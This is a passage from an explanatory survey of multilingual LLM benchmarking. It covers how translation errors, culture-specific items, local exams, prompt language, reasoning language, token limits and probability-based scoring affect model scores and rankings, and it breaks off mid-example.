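In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, published in May, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) estimate how these errors affect scores. They first had professional translators mark errors in 225 segments of EU20, 25 in each of nine languages, with one translator per language. The translators marked about six stretches of text per segment. In one Slovenian item on moral judgments, the options "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" had become identical. In a Danish mathematics problem, 2 miles had become 3 kilometers.

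Of the automatic annotators tested on the 225 segments, GPT-5.2 agreed best with the professionals, with an F1 of 0.55 for marking the same stretches of text. The three models used in the April audit scored only 0.13 to 0.23 and marked far fewer errors than the professionals, so the audit's error counts are rough and may be too low.

The estimate itself uses errors marked by machine in 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. Eight open models answered them, which gave 4,993 answers. For each answer, a logistic regression predicts the probability that it is correct:

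$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\beta_T T + \beta_S S + \beta_{EN}\,y^{EN} + C)$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the translation contains at least one marked error, $S$ is 1 if the English source has a fault, and $y^{EN}$ is 1 if the same model solved the English item. $C$ stands for constants that adjust for the language, the dataset and the model, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. $\beta_T$ therefore compares translations with and without marked errors after adjusting for how hard the item was for that model in English. The researchers convert it into percentage points by averaging the predicted change over all answers.

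| Errors marked by | F1 against professionals | Change in the chance of a correct answer | The same, for items the model solved in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 | −6.8 | −9.0 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 | −4.6 | −6.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 | −5.6 | −6.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.15 | −6.7 | −9.6 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.13 | −7.5 | −10.7 |

Whichever of the four language models annotates the data, a translation error is associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point lower chance of a correct answer. These estimates are considerably uncertain, with a 95% interval of 3.1 to 10.6 points for GPT-5.2. Faults in the English source are associated with a drop of about 3.5 points, but that estimate is not clearly different from zero.

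The effect on a whole test also depends on how common translation errors are. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in the translations behind 63% of the answers. Multiplying that share by the 6.76-point loss gives an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The models answered 73.0% of these items correctly in English and 58.9% in translation, so errors would account for about 30% of the 14-point gap.

Thellmann and colleagues also used the regression to predict each model's score if no translation contained an error. With GPT-5.2's markings, the predicted scores were only 2.0 to 2.5 points higher, a smaller gain than in the first calculation, and the intervals include zero. The two results should roughly agree, and it is unclear why they don't. On the lower figure, errors would explain about 15% of the gap. Under either calculation, most of the gap comes from other causes, including the models' weaker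 command of the languages.

The predicted scores put the eight models in almost the same order as the observed ones, with a rank correlation above 0.999. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that errors lower all scores about equally and rarely change a ranking. But the regression has a single $\beta_T$ for all the models, so it assumes that an error harms each of them equally before the conversion to percentage points. Because the items were also nearly the same for every model, the order could hardly have changed. A proper test would estimate a separate effect of errors for each model.

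The original EU20 paper provides better evidence on rankings. Thellmann and colleagues compared the scores of 17 models with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous replies. The correlation ranged from 0.57 in Czech to 0.90 in Polish across seven languages other than English, and was 0.72 in English. The translated tests thus agreed with users about as well as the English originals did. However, the models differed greatly in strength, so these correlations provide little evidence of how well the tests rank models of similar strength.

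The drop of 6 to 8 points is also a correlation, and item length may explain part of it. Long items give a translator more chances to make an error, and they may be harder to follow in a foreign language even when the translation is perfect. A model's result on the English version captures this difficulty only partly. The automatic annotators hardly agreed on which segments contain any error (0.04, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If their mistakes are random, however, the true effect is larger than the estimate. All eight models are open, the largest with 111 billion parameters, and stronger models may recover the intended meaning of a faulty translation more often.

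### Human and machine translations compared

Comparing items with and without errors does not show whether a correct machine translation is as hard as a human one. In *On the Evaluation Practices in Multilingual NLP*, Choenni, Rajaee and colleagues (2024) used NLLB, an open translation model, to translate four classification datasets into as many as 198 languages. Where human translations existed, scores on the two versions differed by 2.6 points on average. The researchers call machine translation a valid alternative for such tasks but expect larger differences on more complicated tasks.

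The May study cites this work as evidence that machine-translated tests may overstate ability, especially in low-resource languages. Choenni and colleagues do find that benchmarks overstate ability in these languages, but they attribute this to the choice of languages in the benchmarks. On XCOPA, a common-sense test, BLOOMZ averaged 63.0% in the low-resource languages of the original dataset and 54.3% in a wider set of such languages. Both figures come from machine translations, so worse translations in the added languages could explain part of the drop, although the researchers found no meaningful relation between translation quality and scores.

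Their average of 2.6 points also hides larger differences in both directions. On XCOPA, where guessing gives 50%, XLM-R scored 49% on the human Quechua translation and 59% on the machine one. In Swahili, it scored 66% on the human translation and 58% on the machine one. For two other models, scores on the two Quechua versions were within a point of each other. Machine translation can therefore overstate some models' ability in a low-resource language, but not every model's.

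Translations by current language models seem to make tests easier more consistently. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) combines datasets that were translated in different ways. Accuracy was 4.1 points lower than in English on human translations, but only 0.6 points lower on translations that the researchers made with a language model. On PAWS-X, a test of recognizing paraphrases, accuracy was 2.0 to 8.7 points lower in the four human-translated languages, but no more than 1.5 points lower in any of the nine model-translated ones, which include Swahili and Thai. In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, two models did at least as well on machine translations as on the human originals.

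As with XNLI's Urdu items, the machine version may be easier because it stays closer to the English wording, in which case it understates the language gap, or because the human version contains more errors and so overstates the gap. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* favors the first explanation. It tested 25 models on the same XNLI and Belebele items in human and machine translation and concluded that properties of the translation cause part of the loss.

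In small languages, readers still find faults in machine translations. For *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a medical test in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste, people rated human translations 4.43 out of 5 and a language model's translations 4.02. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an Icelandic science item that is only half translated and has the wrong word for "protist". The paper advises against machine-translated tests in small languages, especially if nobody has checked them.

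Machine translation can also favor one model over another, and the regression could not have detected this with its single error coefficient. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested a base model and three fine-tuned versions on GSM8K mathematics problems in Greek. The same family of commercial models produced the fine-tuning data and translated most of the problems.

| Model | 250 human-translated problems | Machine-translated problems |
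|---|---|---|
| Base | 95.6 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuned, "Subset" | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Fine-tuned, "Reasoning" | 93.6 | 95.3 |
| Fine-tuned, "Two-Phase" | 87.6 | 90.4 |

The base model ranks first on the human translations and third on the machine ones. The researchers attribute this to the fine-tuned versions having learned the machine translator's style of Greek. The usual search for test items in the training data would not detect this, because the training data contained the style but not the problems. The 250 human-translated problems were enough to reveal the reversal, at very little cost.

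## Local and culture-specific content

MMLU includes exams on United States law and history. Suppose one of its items asks at what age a person may buy beer, with the options 16, 18, 20 and 21, and the listed answer is 21. The legal age in Estonia is 18, so even if the item is translated accurately into Estonian, a model that gives the Estonian answer is marked wrong. Adding "in the United States" makes the listed answer correct, but the item then tests knowledge of American law in Estonian. Romanou and colleagues similarly note that someone who asks a legal question in Greek or Russian probably lives under different laws from someone who asks it in English.

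The item with the added words can still help measure a language gap, because it tests the same fact in both languages. It is a poor measure of how well a model would serve Estonians, who are more likely to ask about Estonian law. It can also distort comparisons between models, because it doesn't test what a model trained on a lot of Estonian text has learned about Estonia.

### How much of MMLU is culturally sensitive

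Singh and colleagues measured how common such items are by having 200 annotators review a sample of 2,850 items, 50 chosen at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. At least three annotators judged whether answering each English item correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. An item was labeled with each requirement that at least half of its annotators chose. Items with at least one label count as culturally sensitive, and the rest count as culturally agnostic.

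By this rule, 792 items (28%) are culturally sensitive. Most of them require geographic knowledge, and hardly any depend on dialect. Among the items tied to one region, 64.5% concern North America and 20.4% Europe. Among those tied to one culture, 86.5% are Western, and about three quarters of the Western ones require knowledge of the United States. The culturally sensitive share is 68% in the humanities but only about 3% in science and mathematics. Every item in Moral Scenarios counts as sensitive because the instruction mentions moral standards in the US. Each subject contributed 50 items regardless of its size in MMLU, so the 28% is an unweighted average over subjects.

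Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models from 2024 in each language, on all the annotated items and on each subset. Compared with the full set, an average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic items, by a total of 3.7 places, and 5.7 models changed rank on the sensitive items, by a total of 7.3 places. They conclude that cultural sensitivity has a significant effect on rankings and recommend reporting the two subsets separately.

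The comparison makes the effect look larger than it is. Agnostic items make up 72% of the full set, so model rankings on them have to resemble the full ranking more closely. The sensitive subset is smaller and therefore noisier. It also covers different subjects. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive items and 10% of the agnostic ones, while science and mathematics questions make up 3% and 45%. A model that is better at history than at physics will rank higher on the sensitive items without knowing more about any culture. The researchers also made a smaller version with 200 items of each kind, and report that rankings still moved more on the sensitive items.

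The moves are small in any case. Fourteen models form 91 pairs, and if most moves are swaps between neighbors, 7.3 places means that about four pairs changed order. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, would then be about 0.92. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ranked 29 models on equal numbers of sensitive and agnostic MMLU items and found almost the same agreement, with tau between 0.91 and 0.94 in English and in five translations. This agreement is less surprising given that the sensitive items are mostly about the United States. Neither subset contains much about Estonia, so comparing the two rankings cannot show which model knows the most about Estonia.

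### Adapting items in translation

One remedy is to let translators change content that does not fit the target culture. *XCOPA* (Ponti, Glavaš and colleagues, 2020) did this with COPA, an English test of everyday causes and effects. In one item, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the model must choose whether she then pours milk in the bowl or loses her appetite. The researchers hired one translator for each of 11 languages, including Estonian, Tamil and Quechua. Translators could paraphrase an unfamiliar concept, replace it with a similar one or, as a last resort, write the English term in the local script. For example, "faucet" became "pipe" in Tamil and Haitian Creole, while "bowling ball" was written in Tamil script.

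Before translating, each translator chose an answer to the English item. In the test set, these choices matched the majority choice of the 11 translators for 94.8% of the items in Quechua, 98.2% in Estonian and 100% in Indonesian. Ponti and colleagues examined the 16 validation items on which anyone disagreed. They attributed the disagreement on two of them to the translators' cultural background and found the other 14 ambiguous for everyone. In one of the two, a judge pounds a gavel, and deciding whether the cause was uproar in the courtroom or the jury announcing its verdict takes some knowledge of how American trials work.

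High agreement among translators is weak evidence that an item suits its new readers, because professional translators from English probably know more about American courtrooms than most Quechua speakers do. The adapted items are also no longer exactly parallel, since a question about a pipe may be slightly easier or harder than one about a faucet. That difference seems acceptable for everyday scenes, but adaptation doesn't work for facts. If the translator of the beer question replaces the United States with Estonia, the answer changes from 21 to 18, and the item now tests knowledge of a different law.

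### Local exams

INCLUDE needs no adapting, because its questions come from local exams. Its full collection has 197,243 questions from 1,926 exams, with about 40% of the questions taken from earlier datasets. Romanou and colleagues classified 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, such as those in mathematics. Another 18.8% concern local laws, regulations or procedures, 16.4% concern culture or history, and 30.4% might depend on the region less directly. Romanou and colleagues labelled whole exams instead of single questions, so a question about braking distance in a driving test would count as regional.

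Region and subject are hard to separate in such a collection. GPT-4o, the strongest model tested in 2024, did badly on some regional exams. It scored 43.2% on Persian professional certification, compared with more than 66% on Persian geography and sociology. But mathematics and chemistry, which need no local knowledge, were also among its weakest subjects. History allows a fairer comparison because some countries have exams on both their own history and world history. GPT-4o scored higher on world history in every language that had both kinds of exam, except Telugu. This suggests that it lacked local knowledge, though the national history exams may have been harder.

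When a benchmark takes its questions from local exams, there is no guarantee that they are equally hard across languages, or even of the same kind. Thellmann and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to label each item in INCLUDE and found that 69% of the Lithuanian items were culturally sensitive, compared with 17% of the Estonian ones. A model that knows less about Lithuania than about subjects like chemistry could therefore score lower in Lithuanian than in Estonian, even if it understands both languages equally well.

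### Questions written for the benchmark

Exams leave out much of what people know about their surroundings. For *Global PIQA* (2025), more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote or collected questions about everyday life in languages they speak. The local set has 100 questions in each of 136 language varieties, and every question has one right and one wrong solution. About 60% of the questions refer to local foods, customs or other things specific to a culture, partly because the organizers prioritized such questions when they cut larger contributions down to 100.

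A separate parallel set has 103 four-option questions in 131 language varieties. Two native English speakers wrote the questions to depend as little as possible on culture, and native speakers of the other languages corrected machine translations. The organizers still had to drop six questions from every language. One depended on the difference between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. They had to drop two more from the set in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, because it has no words for north, south, east and west. An item that looks culturally agnostic in English can therefore fail in another language. Global MMLU's labels have the same weakness because annotators judged only the English text.

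Having both sets helps distinguish a weak command of a language from missing local knowledge. On the parallel set, Gemma 4 31B, the best open model tested, averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in sub-Saharan African ones. Local customs can explain little of that difference. In Lingala, by contrast, the best score was 92% on the parallel set and 72% on the local one, and in Plateau Malagasy the best scores were 95% and 76%. *Global PIQA* interprets these drops as a sign that cultural knowledge is weaker than linguistic ability.

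That is a reasonable first guess, but other factors may also explain the scores. Random guessing gets half of the local questions right and a quarter of the parallel ones, which helps to explain why the best score in Ekpeye was 65% on the local set and 33% on the parallel one. With 100 questions, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points. The organizers also say that the local questions vary substantially in difficulty between languages, so the Lingala ones may be harder.

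### Local and English questions in the same language

In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) tested more directly what changes when the content is local. They sampled paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages. Annotators rated each topic from 1 (specific to the language, such as a Swedish singer unknown abroad) to 5 (known worldwide, such as YouTube), and the researchers discarded topics rated above 3. Native speakers wrote questions with one short answer, a second group reviewed them, and two more people answered each one. The researchers kept a question only if both accepted the original answer. This produced 500 questions per language.

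Professional translators then translated the questions in both directions. Swedish, for example, has 500 questions about things that matter to Swedish speakers and 500 translated into Swedish about things that matter to English speakers. Differences in a model's scores on the two sets come mainly from the content and partly from the translation.

For GPT-4o, the differences between the two sets ranged from 22 points in one direction to 14 in the other, depending on the language. The corresponding figures were 21 and 15 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 13 and 17 for Llama 3.1 405B. The published scores use half of the questions, 250 per set, so chance could explain a difference of about eight points, but not one of 20. The order of the languages also changed, with rank correlations between the two sets of 0.45 to 0.88 for single models. A developer who used translated questions to decide which languages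 need work could pick the wrong ones.

Local questions also vary in difficulty between languages, which makes scores hard to compare. Tagalog had the second highest average score of the 31 languages, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that its writers asked simpler questions.

The 11 models ranked in the same order by average score on both kinds of question, and the researchers conclude that translated data may be suitable for comparing models on average. However, gains and losses in different languages largely cancelled out in the average, so the ranking could still differ in individual languages such as Khmer or Swedish. The scoring method may also have kept the overall ranking stable. A reply had to match a reference answer exactly after some cleaning, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 72B averaged 2.5%, against 19.7% for the base version. A model that often fails to give a short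 answer in the right form will rank near the bottom whatever the questions are about.

The leading models answered local questions better in the original language than in English translation, by 6.4 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 6.1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.1 for GPT-4o. English is usually a model's best language, but here asking in the language in which people discuss the topic helped more. A language gap measured with questions translated from English probably includes a similar advantage for English, so it would overstate how much a model loses when people use their own language to ask about their own country.

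### Expert questions and the effect of filtering

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of 2,278 questions written by 261 experts from India, among them journalists, scholars and artists. The questions cover subjects such as food, law, literature and religion, and are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English. For each question, experts also listed criteria for what a good answer should include or avoid, and gave each criterion a weight. A model checks the reply against the list, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

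To keep the test difficult, OpenAI tried each question on its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only the questions that a majority of them failed to answer acceptably. This filter puts the models used for it at a disadvantage. Suppose that models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions well. Both succeed on 45, only A on 15, only B on 15, and neither on 25. If the test makers keep only the 40 questions that A failed, A scores 0 and B scores 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

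OpenAI's filter is milder than this, because one of its models could fail a question that the others answered, or answer one that the others failed. OpenAI still warns that the selection may distort GPT-5's relative performance and could put all OpenAI models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. Later OpenAI models may share some of the gaps of the four used in the filter, so the disadvantage may extend to them. The filter may explain why an OpenAI model trails slightly on IndQA, but it is unlikely to explain a lead.

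OpenAI plans to use the test mainly to track progress within a model family, but the filter affects that comparison too. It lowers the scores of the older models used in the selection, so a newer model with different weaknesses will appear to have improved even if it is no better overall.

OpenAI says that IndQA is "not a language leaderboard", because the questions are not identical across languages. Filtering out questions that the models handled well will also bring the scores in different languages closer together than they would have been on the original questions. This is because almost all the questions remain in a language where the models fail nearly everything, including easy ones, while only the hardest remain in a language they handle well.

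### Can translated MMLU replace a native test?

Translated tests could save the considerable work of creating native ones if both ranked models in the same way. Thellmann and colleagues tested whether they do for Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish. In seven pairings, they compared native tests with about 2,800 MMLU items that DeepL had translated into the same language. The 29 models ranged from 360 million to 123 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

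The rankings agreed most for Skolprov, a set of Swedish university admission and professional licensing exams, with a tau of 0.89, and least for SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, with a tau of 0.51. The 29 models form 406 pairs, of which about 22 changed order for Skolprov and about 100 for SwedishFacts.

A high tau proves little here, because large models beat small ones at nearly everything. The researchers divide their models into four size groups of seven, eight, seven and seven. If two tests ranked the groups identically but ordered the models within each group at random, the 315 pairs from different groups would all agree, the other 91 would cancel out on average, and tau would be 315/406, or 0.78. Two tests can therefore reach that figure when all they have in common is that large models score higher than small ones.

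Thellmann and colleagues therefore asked whether translated MMLU adds anything to what simpler facts about a model already predict. They fitted two regressions for each pairing, one nested inside the other:

$$N = c_0 + c_1 \log P + c_2 B$$

$$N = c_0 + c_1 \log P + c_2 B + c_3 T$$

Here $N$ is the model's score on the native test, $P$ is its number of parameters, $T$ is its score on translated MMLU, and $B$ is its Belebele score in the same language, used as a measure of language skill. If the second equation fits clearly better, translated MMLU helps predict the native score even after accounting for model size and reading comprehension.

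They call the evidence robust if the improvement is statistically significant, the interval for $c_3$ excludes zero when they resample the models 5,000 times, and $c_3$ stays positive and significant after they remove any one of the 17 model families. They call it marginal if the improvement is significant but one or both of the other conditions fail. The table's variance columns give the share of the variance in models' native scores that each equation accounts for.

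| Native test | Culturally sensitive items | Tau | Variance explained by size and Belebele | With translated MMLU added | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish) | 14% | 0.89 | 85.6% | 98.4% | Robust |
| School exams (Estonian) | 45% | 0.88 | 95.4% | 97.9% | Robust |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian) | 69% | 0.87 | 89.0% | 96.5% | Robust |
| Public broadcaster's quizzes (Norwegian) | 86% | 0.85 | 93.4% | 97.5% | Robust |
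| Citizenship and residence tests (Danish) | 95% | 0.82 | 95.1% | 96.0% | Marginal |
| INCLUDE (Estonian) | 17% | 0.72 | 81.8% | 87.7% | Marginal |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish) | 98% | 0.51 | 35.3% | 38.8% | None |

For the Danish tests, the regressions show a weaker link with translated MMLU than the tau of 0.82 suggests. Model size and Belebele alone explain 95.1% of the variance, and translated MMLU accounts for only about a fifth of the remainder. For Skolprov, it accounts for about nine tenths of the remainder. When the researchers added each model's score on the English MMLU items to both equations, translated MMLU still improved the prediction significantly in six of the seven pairings, so it provides information that the English test does not.

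Skolprov's content explains much of its good result. Of its 545 items, 340 come from licensing exams for physicians, dentists, audiologists and pharmacists, and 125 from a mathematics and physics test. MMLU covers the same fields, so translated MMLU is a good substitute for a Swedish exam in medicine and mathematics, but not necessarily a good test of knowledge about Sweden.

Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test works best when its content overlaps with the native test's, and less reliably when the native test is strongly local. The share of culturally sensitive items does not, by itself, predict well how a translated test will work. The Norwegian quizzes are 86% sensitive and still give robust evidence, while INCLUDE's Estonian part is only 17% sensitive and gives marginal evidence, perhaps because it has just 224 items. The proposed pattern is plausible but far from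 established, since it rests on only seven pairings.

SwedishFacts is the only test for which translated MMLU added nothing significant, but this result is hard to interpret because SwedishFacts is also the only test without answer options. A model has to recall a name or a date, whereas in MMLU it can recognize the right answer among four. The weak agreement could come from the Swedish content, from the harder task of recalling an answer, or from the way the replies were marked. The Norwegian and Danish tests also have a lot of local content, but they provide answer options, and their rankings agree with translated MMLU much better. In MultiLoKo, the ranking of models by average score was the same for local and translated questions, both of which were open-ended. Both findings suggest that the format matters, though neither isolates its effect. A multiple-choice version of SwedishFacts would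 be a better test, as would open-ended questions on subjects that are not local. The null result is also imprecise. The interval for $c_3$ runs from −0.10 to 0.33, so translated MMLU may still make a useful contribution.

Translated MMLU can separate strong models from weak ones in these languages, but it is much less dependable for identifying the best one, even where the evidence is robust. For Skolprov, the native and translated tests have the same five models at the top, but only one model is in the top three of both. The two tests also have only one top-three model in common for the Lithuanian exams and for the Norwegian quizzes, and their top fives for the Norwegian quizzes differ by one model.

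## Prompts, reasoning language and answer scoring

Two laboratories can run the same model on the same items and publish different scores. The prompt, the language the model reasons in, the maximum reply length and the scoring rule all affect the result, and a benchmark's items do not specify most of these.

In *HELM Arabic*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry describe a leaderboard that Stanford University and the company Arabic.AI produced from seven Arabic test sets. The prompts label the answer options with Arabic letters and contain no worked examples. They disabled thinking, the reasoning that many recent models write before they answer, where it was optional and left out models in which it could not be turned off.

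Each choice limits what can be concluded from the ranking. Arabic letters are closer to how people use the models in Arabic, as Mai and colleagues argue, but a model that knows the answer can lose points if it is used to Latin letters. Without worked examples, a model has to understand the task from the instructions alone. Disabling thinking puts all the models under the same condition, but it tests some of them in a weaker mode than people would use for a hard question. Because of the exclusions, the top model is the best of those that can answer without thinking, not necessarily the best at Arabic. Arabic.AI's own LLM-X came first. That doesn't make the rules unfair, but the ranking doesn't show how LLM-X would compare with a model that always thinks.

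### Instructions, worked examples and option letters

The evidence on the language of the instructions is mixed. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) compared English system prompts with prompts in the language of the question, using three models and three benchmarks. With English prompts, accuracy was slightly lower and varied significantly more between languages. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), however, models that graded other models' replies in Spanish and Basque did better when the grading instructions were in English. Translating the whole item, not just the instructions, lowered accuracy on the culture-specific tasks of *CulturALL* (2026) by 8.08 points, to 36.40%. Benchmark makers therefore can't assume that either choice of language is neutral. English instructions keep the wording constant but mix two languages whenever the question isn't in English,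 while translated instructions can contain translation errors.

Worked examples used to matter much more than they do now. In 2022, *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* varied the language of the examples while PaLM solved MGSM problems with English reasoning steps.

| Examples in the prompt | English score | Thai score | Thai gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the language of the problem | 62.4 | 49.6 | 12.8 |
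| One each in six languages, not including Thai | 57.6 | 46.8 | 10.8 |
| In English | 62.4 | 17.2 | 45.2 |

Using English examples more than tripled the Thai gap, even though the model and problems were the same. The researchers also had to give GPT-3 fewer than six examples in some languages, because the same examples took up more of its limited prompt in those languages. Models tuned to follow instructions depend less on examples, which is why Mai and colleagues could omit them.

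The letters that label the answer options can also affect scores. *ArabicMMLU* (2024) introduced a set of Arabic school exam questions, and all the open models it tested did best with an English prompt and Latin letters. HELM Arabic includes this test but uses Arabic letters, which may put older models at a disadvantage. In *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025), a language model translated and answered a 30-question physics test. The option letters were Latin in most languages, but some questions or replies used local letters. A marking program that recognizes only one set of letters will misread replies that use the other.

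The same problem arises when a program reads probabilities instead of replies, and the accuracy score may not reveal it. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested Jais, a model built for Arabic, on 4,927 Arabic medical questions. Jais assigned only 48% of its probability to Latin option letters. When the program also counted the Arabic letters, the total rose to 93% and the chosen option changed for 1,746 questions, or 35.4%. Accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 30.8%, because 922 of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another and most of the others canceled out. But the share of answers scored as option C rose from 28.5% to 59.6%.

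### The language of the reasoning

The original MGSM experiments also compared reasoning languages. PaLM averaged 48.1% when it reasoned in the language of the problem, 51.3% when it reasoned in English, and 55.0% when Google Translate first put the problem into English. For GPT-3, the figures were 26.4%, 31.6% and 45.6%. On the Thai problems, however, PaLM scored higher when it reasoned in Thai (52.8%) than in English (49.6%).

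Recent models write much longer reasoning and often ignore a request to write it in a particular language. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of six open models in 11 languages. The researchers first named the reasoning language in the instructions. Then they also began the model's reasoning with a sentence, written in that language, saying that the model would think in that language. The table shows results for the two largest models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

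| Test | Model | Reasoning in the requested language, instruction only | The same, with forced opening | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | R1-Distill 32B | 94.0 | 98.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 |
| MGSM | Skywork-OR1 32B | 83.1 | 98.6 | 75.4 | 71.9 |
| GPQA | R1-Distill 32B | 42.3 | 96.6 | 40.3 | 33.4 |
| GPQA | Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.8 | 94.7 | 53.6 | 39.8 |
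| AIME | R1-Distill 32B | 46.3 | 97.9 | 25.5 | 17.0 |
| AIME | Skywork-OR1 32B | 32.9 | 95.8 | 44.8 | 29.6 |

Forcing the reasoning language lowered scores only slightly on MGSM but by 7 to 15 points on the harder tests. It also reduced Skywork's lead on AIME from 19 points to 13. With the instruction alone, the comparison is less fair than it looks, because a model that reasons in Swahili as instructed is compared with one that still reasons in English.

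Making a model reason in the language of the question lowers accuracy mainly in languages with little training data. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tested this with s1-32B, which normally reasons in English. Its accuracy fell from 91.2% to 90.5% in seven high-resource languages, and from 80.8% to 73.4% in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The gap between the two groups grew from 10.4 to 17.1 points.

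*The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (Saji, Dabre and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the advantage of English reasoning was larger on GPQA than on MGSM. But a model reasoning in English may mistranslate the question before it starts. A judge model attributed 77% of the wrong MGSM answers in low-resource languages to such errors, and 30% in high-resource ones. English reasoning can still be more accurate overall, because these percentages cover only the wrong answers.

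Forcing can also do harm that has nothing to do with language. Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on PolyMath's three harder levels. Asking it to think in the language of the prompt had no effect, and it still did so in only 0.2% of cases outside English. Starting its reasoning with a phrase in that language raised the rate to 87.6% and lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 27.6%. On a set of open-ended writing tasks, the same method lowered the average score outside English from 79.9 to 67.7. But it also lowered the English score, from 90.8 to 57.3, although the model reasoned in English both times. The forced opening itself must have caused that drop, so it may explain much of the loss in the other languages too. On PolyMath, forcing lowered the English score by less than a point, which makes the reasoning language a more likely cause there.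 (Those figures still need some caution, because the unforced model scored only 24.6% on the English problems, well below its average in the other languages.)

Training a model to reason in the user's language avoids the artificial opening. Mofakhami and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on the same problems, one to reason only in English and the other in 45 languages. Outside English, the multilingual version scored 11.1% on PolyMath, compared with 18.6% for the English-reasoning version, but it scored at most about three points lower on the other five tests. The large losses from forcing a model to reason in the user's language are therefore a poor estimate of what a model trained to do so would lose, except perhaps in hard mathematics.

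A test should let the model reason in any language if the model's users only need correct answers. If they also want to check the reasoning, the test has to require the model to reason in their language and report how often it complied.

### Token limits

Most tests limit how many tokens a model may write. Tokenizers use more tokens for the same content in some languages than in others, so the same limit leaves less room in those languages. *Mind the Cap* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) compares token counts for parallel sentences in FLORES-200. With Qwen3-8B's tokenizer, German takes 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Swahili 1.94 times and Thai 2.55 times.

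Suppose a test has equal numbers of short, medium and long problems, whose English solutions take 150, 250 and 350 tokens. A model solves 90% of each kind in both English and Thai if it has enough tokens to finish. With a limit of 400 tokens, it finishes every English solution and scores 90%. The Thai solutions take 2.55 times as many tokens (about 383, 638 and 893), so it finishes only the short ones and scores 30%. The limit causes the whole 60-point gap, and raising it to 1,020 tokens for Thai, 2.55 times the English limit, removes the gap.

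Goyal and Ray measured how token limits affect MGSM scores by comparing reasoning in the original language with translating the problem into English first. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B solved 6.2% of the Thai problems when it reasoned in Thai and 47.8% when it translated them first. Raising the limit for Thai reasoning to 652 tokens increased its score to 45.1%, so the limit caused nearly all of the 42-point difference. Starting from 1,024 tokens, the same 2.55-fold increase added only 0.15 points. A very tight limit can also favor reasoning in the original language, because translation uses up tokens before the solution starts. On Swahili problems with a limit of 128 tokens, reasoning in Swahili scored 8.7% and translating first scored 0.6%.

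A token limit can distort a score even if it cuts off only some replies. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) found that, on English GSM8K problems with a limit of 512 tokens, 99.0% of finished answers were correct, compared with 31.8% of cut-off answers. The problems with cut-off answers were probably harder too, so some of those answers would have been wrong even without the limit.

Scaling the limit for each language is only a rough correction. In Goyal and Ray's data, replies differed less in length between languages than the parallel sentences did, so the scaled limits were too generous. A higher limit also doesn't always help. Even with 4,096 tokens, 93.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's Thai replies contained no readable answer. Goyal and Ray recommend reporting accuracy at several limits, which would show whether a gap closes as the limit rises.

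Long token sequences are also associated with low scores for other reasons. In *The Token Tax* (2025), languages with more tokens per word had lower accuracy in all 50 combinations of model and subject, though the association was statistically significant in only 24. Tokenizers split text into more tokens when their training data contains little of that language, so the pattern may reflect a lack of training data as much as the extra tokens.

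### Scoring options by probability

With log-likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, so there is no limit to hit and no answer to extract. A program gives the model the question followed by each option in turn and records how probable the model finds the option's text. For option $i$ with tokens $a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}, \ldots$ after the prompt $x$, the raw score is

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_{i,j} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \ldots, a_{i,j-1})$$

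The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the sum, so short options have an advantage. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare this score with two corrections:

$$s_i^{\text{char}} = \frac{\ell_i}{c_i} \qquad\qquad s_i^{\text{PMI}} = \ell_i - \log P(a_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of characters in the option, and $P(a_i)$ is the probability the model gives the option without the question. The second correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), removes the advantage that common phrases have regardless of the question.

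Suppose the question is how to mend a leaking bicycle tube, and a model produces these values:

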